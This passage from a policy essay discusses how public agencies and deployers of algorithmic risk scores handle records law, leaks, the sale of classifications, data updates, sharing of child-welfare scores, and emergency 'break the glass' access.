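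Public agencies must also follow public-records laws, and a confidentiality clause in a contract doesn't necessarily exempt them. These laws commonly protect files whose release would seriously invade someone's privacy, so a stranger should not be able to obtain a named claimant's flag. They may give less protection to statistics, contracts and documents about the model, which the public has good reason to see. Other laws require agencies to keep records for a fixed period. An agency that can't yet delete an expired flag can move it to an archive that caseworkers can't search.

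Software cannot stop a caseworker from reading a flag aloud, writing it in a notebook or photographing the screen. The allegation in Pittsburgh concerns a single spoken sentence. Access logs can narrow down who might have passed something on, which is easier when fewer people have access.

The deployer may want to sell its classifications. Voluntary controls offer little protection if its business plan changes, because it can change its contracts, remove its access limits and extend its expiry dates. If it charges for each query, it also has a reason to want more queries. The Dutch certificate suggests that a public body can also come to depend on income from screening.

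A deployer that sells its records can also provide updates for free, so that buyers save no money by skipping corrections. Indiana's courts charge bulk buyers one cent for a closed case and 10 or 15 cents for an open or newly added one, but nothing for updates to cases they have already supplied. Minnesota requires weekly updates but charges a monthly fee for them, which gives a dishonest buyer a small reason to let the subscription lapse and keep using the old data.

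Tight controls can also prevent good uses. Rittenhouse (2026) found that Allegheny County's tool reduced disparities between Black and white children in decisions to investigate and in removals from home. The county would have missed that benefit if it had never created the scores. But it officially kept the scores within call screening, so the finding supports creating a score more than it supports sharing one.

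Sharing scores with investigators might also help sometimes. Among children with the highest score for risk of placement, 0.65% later went to hospital because of a self-inflicted injury or suicide attempt, compared with 0.03% of children with the lowest score. An investigator who knew the score might look more carefully for signs of distress. But more than 99% of the highest-scoring children had no such hospital visit, and the investigator might treat the score as evidence against the parents. The county could train investigators to look for signs of self-harm in every home without showing them any scores.

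Withholding a label can also lead recipients to guess, as employers appear to have done under ban-the-box laws. If the housing office does need to prevent fraud, the agency should give it a way to do so, such as the narrow question about income checks.

Hospitals use a method known as "break the glass" for emergencies. A doctor who normally can't open a restricted record may do so after entering a reason, and the system alerts a reviewer. A deployer could use the same method for a credible threat of violence, so staff can warn the police without waiting for the usual approval. Somebody has to read the reasons afterwards and act on bad ones, or staff may start using the override in ordinary cases.
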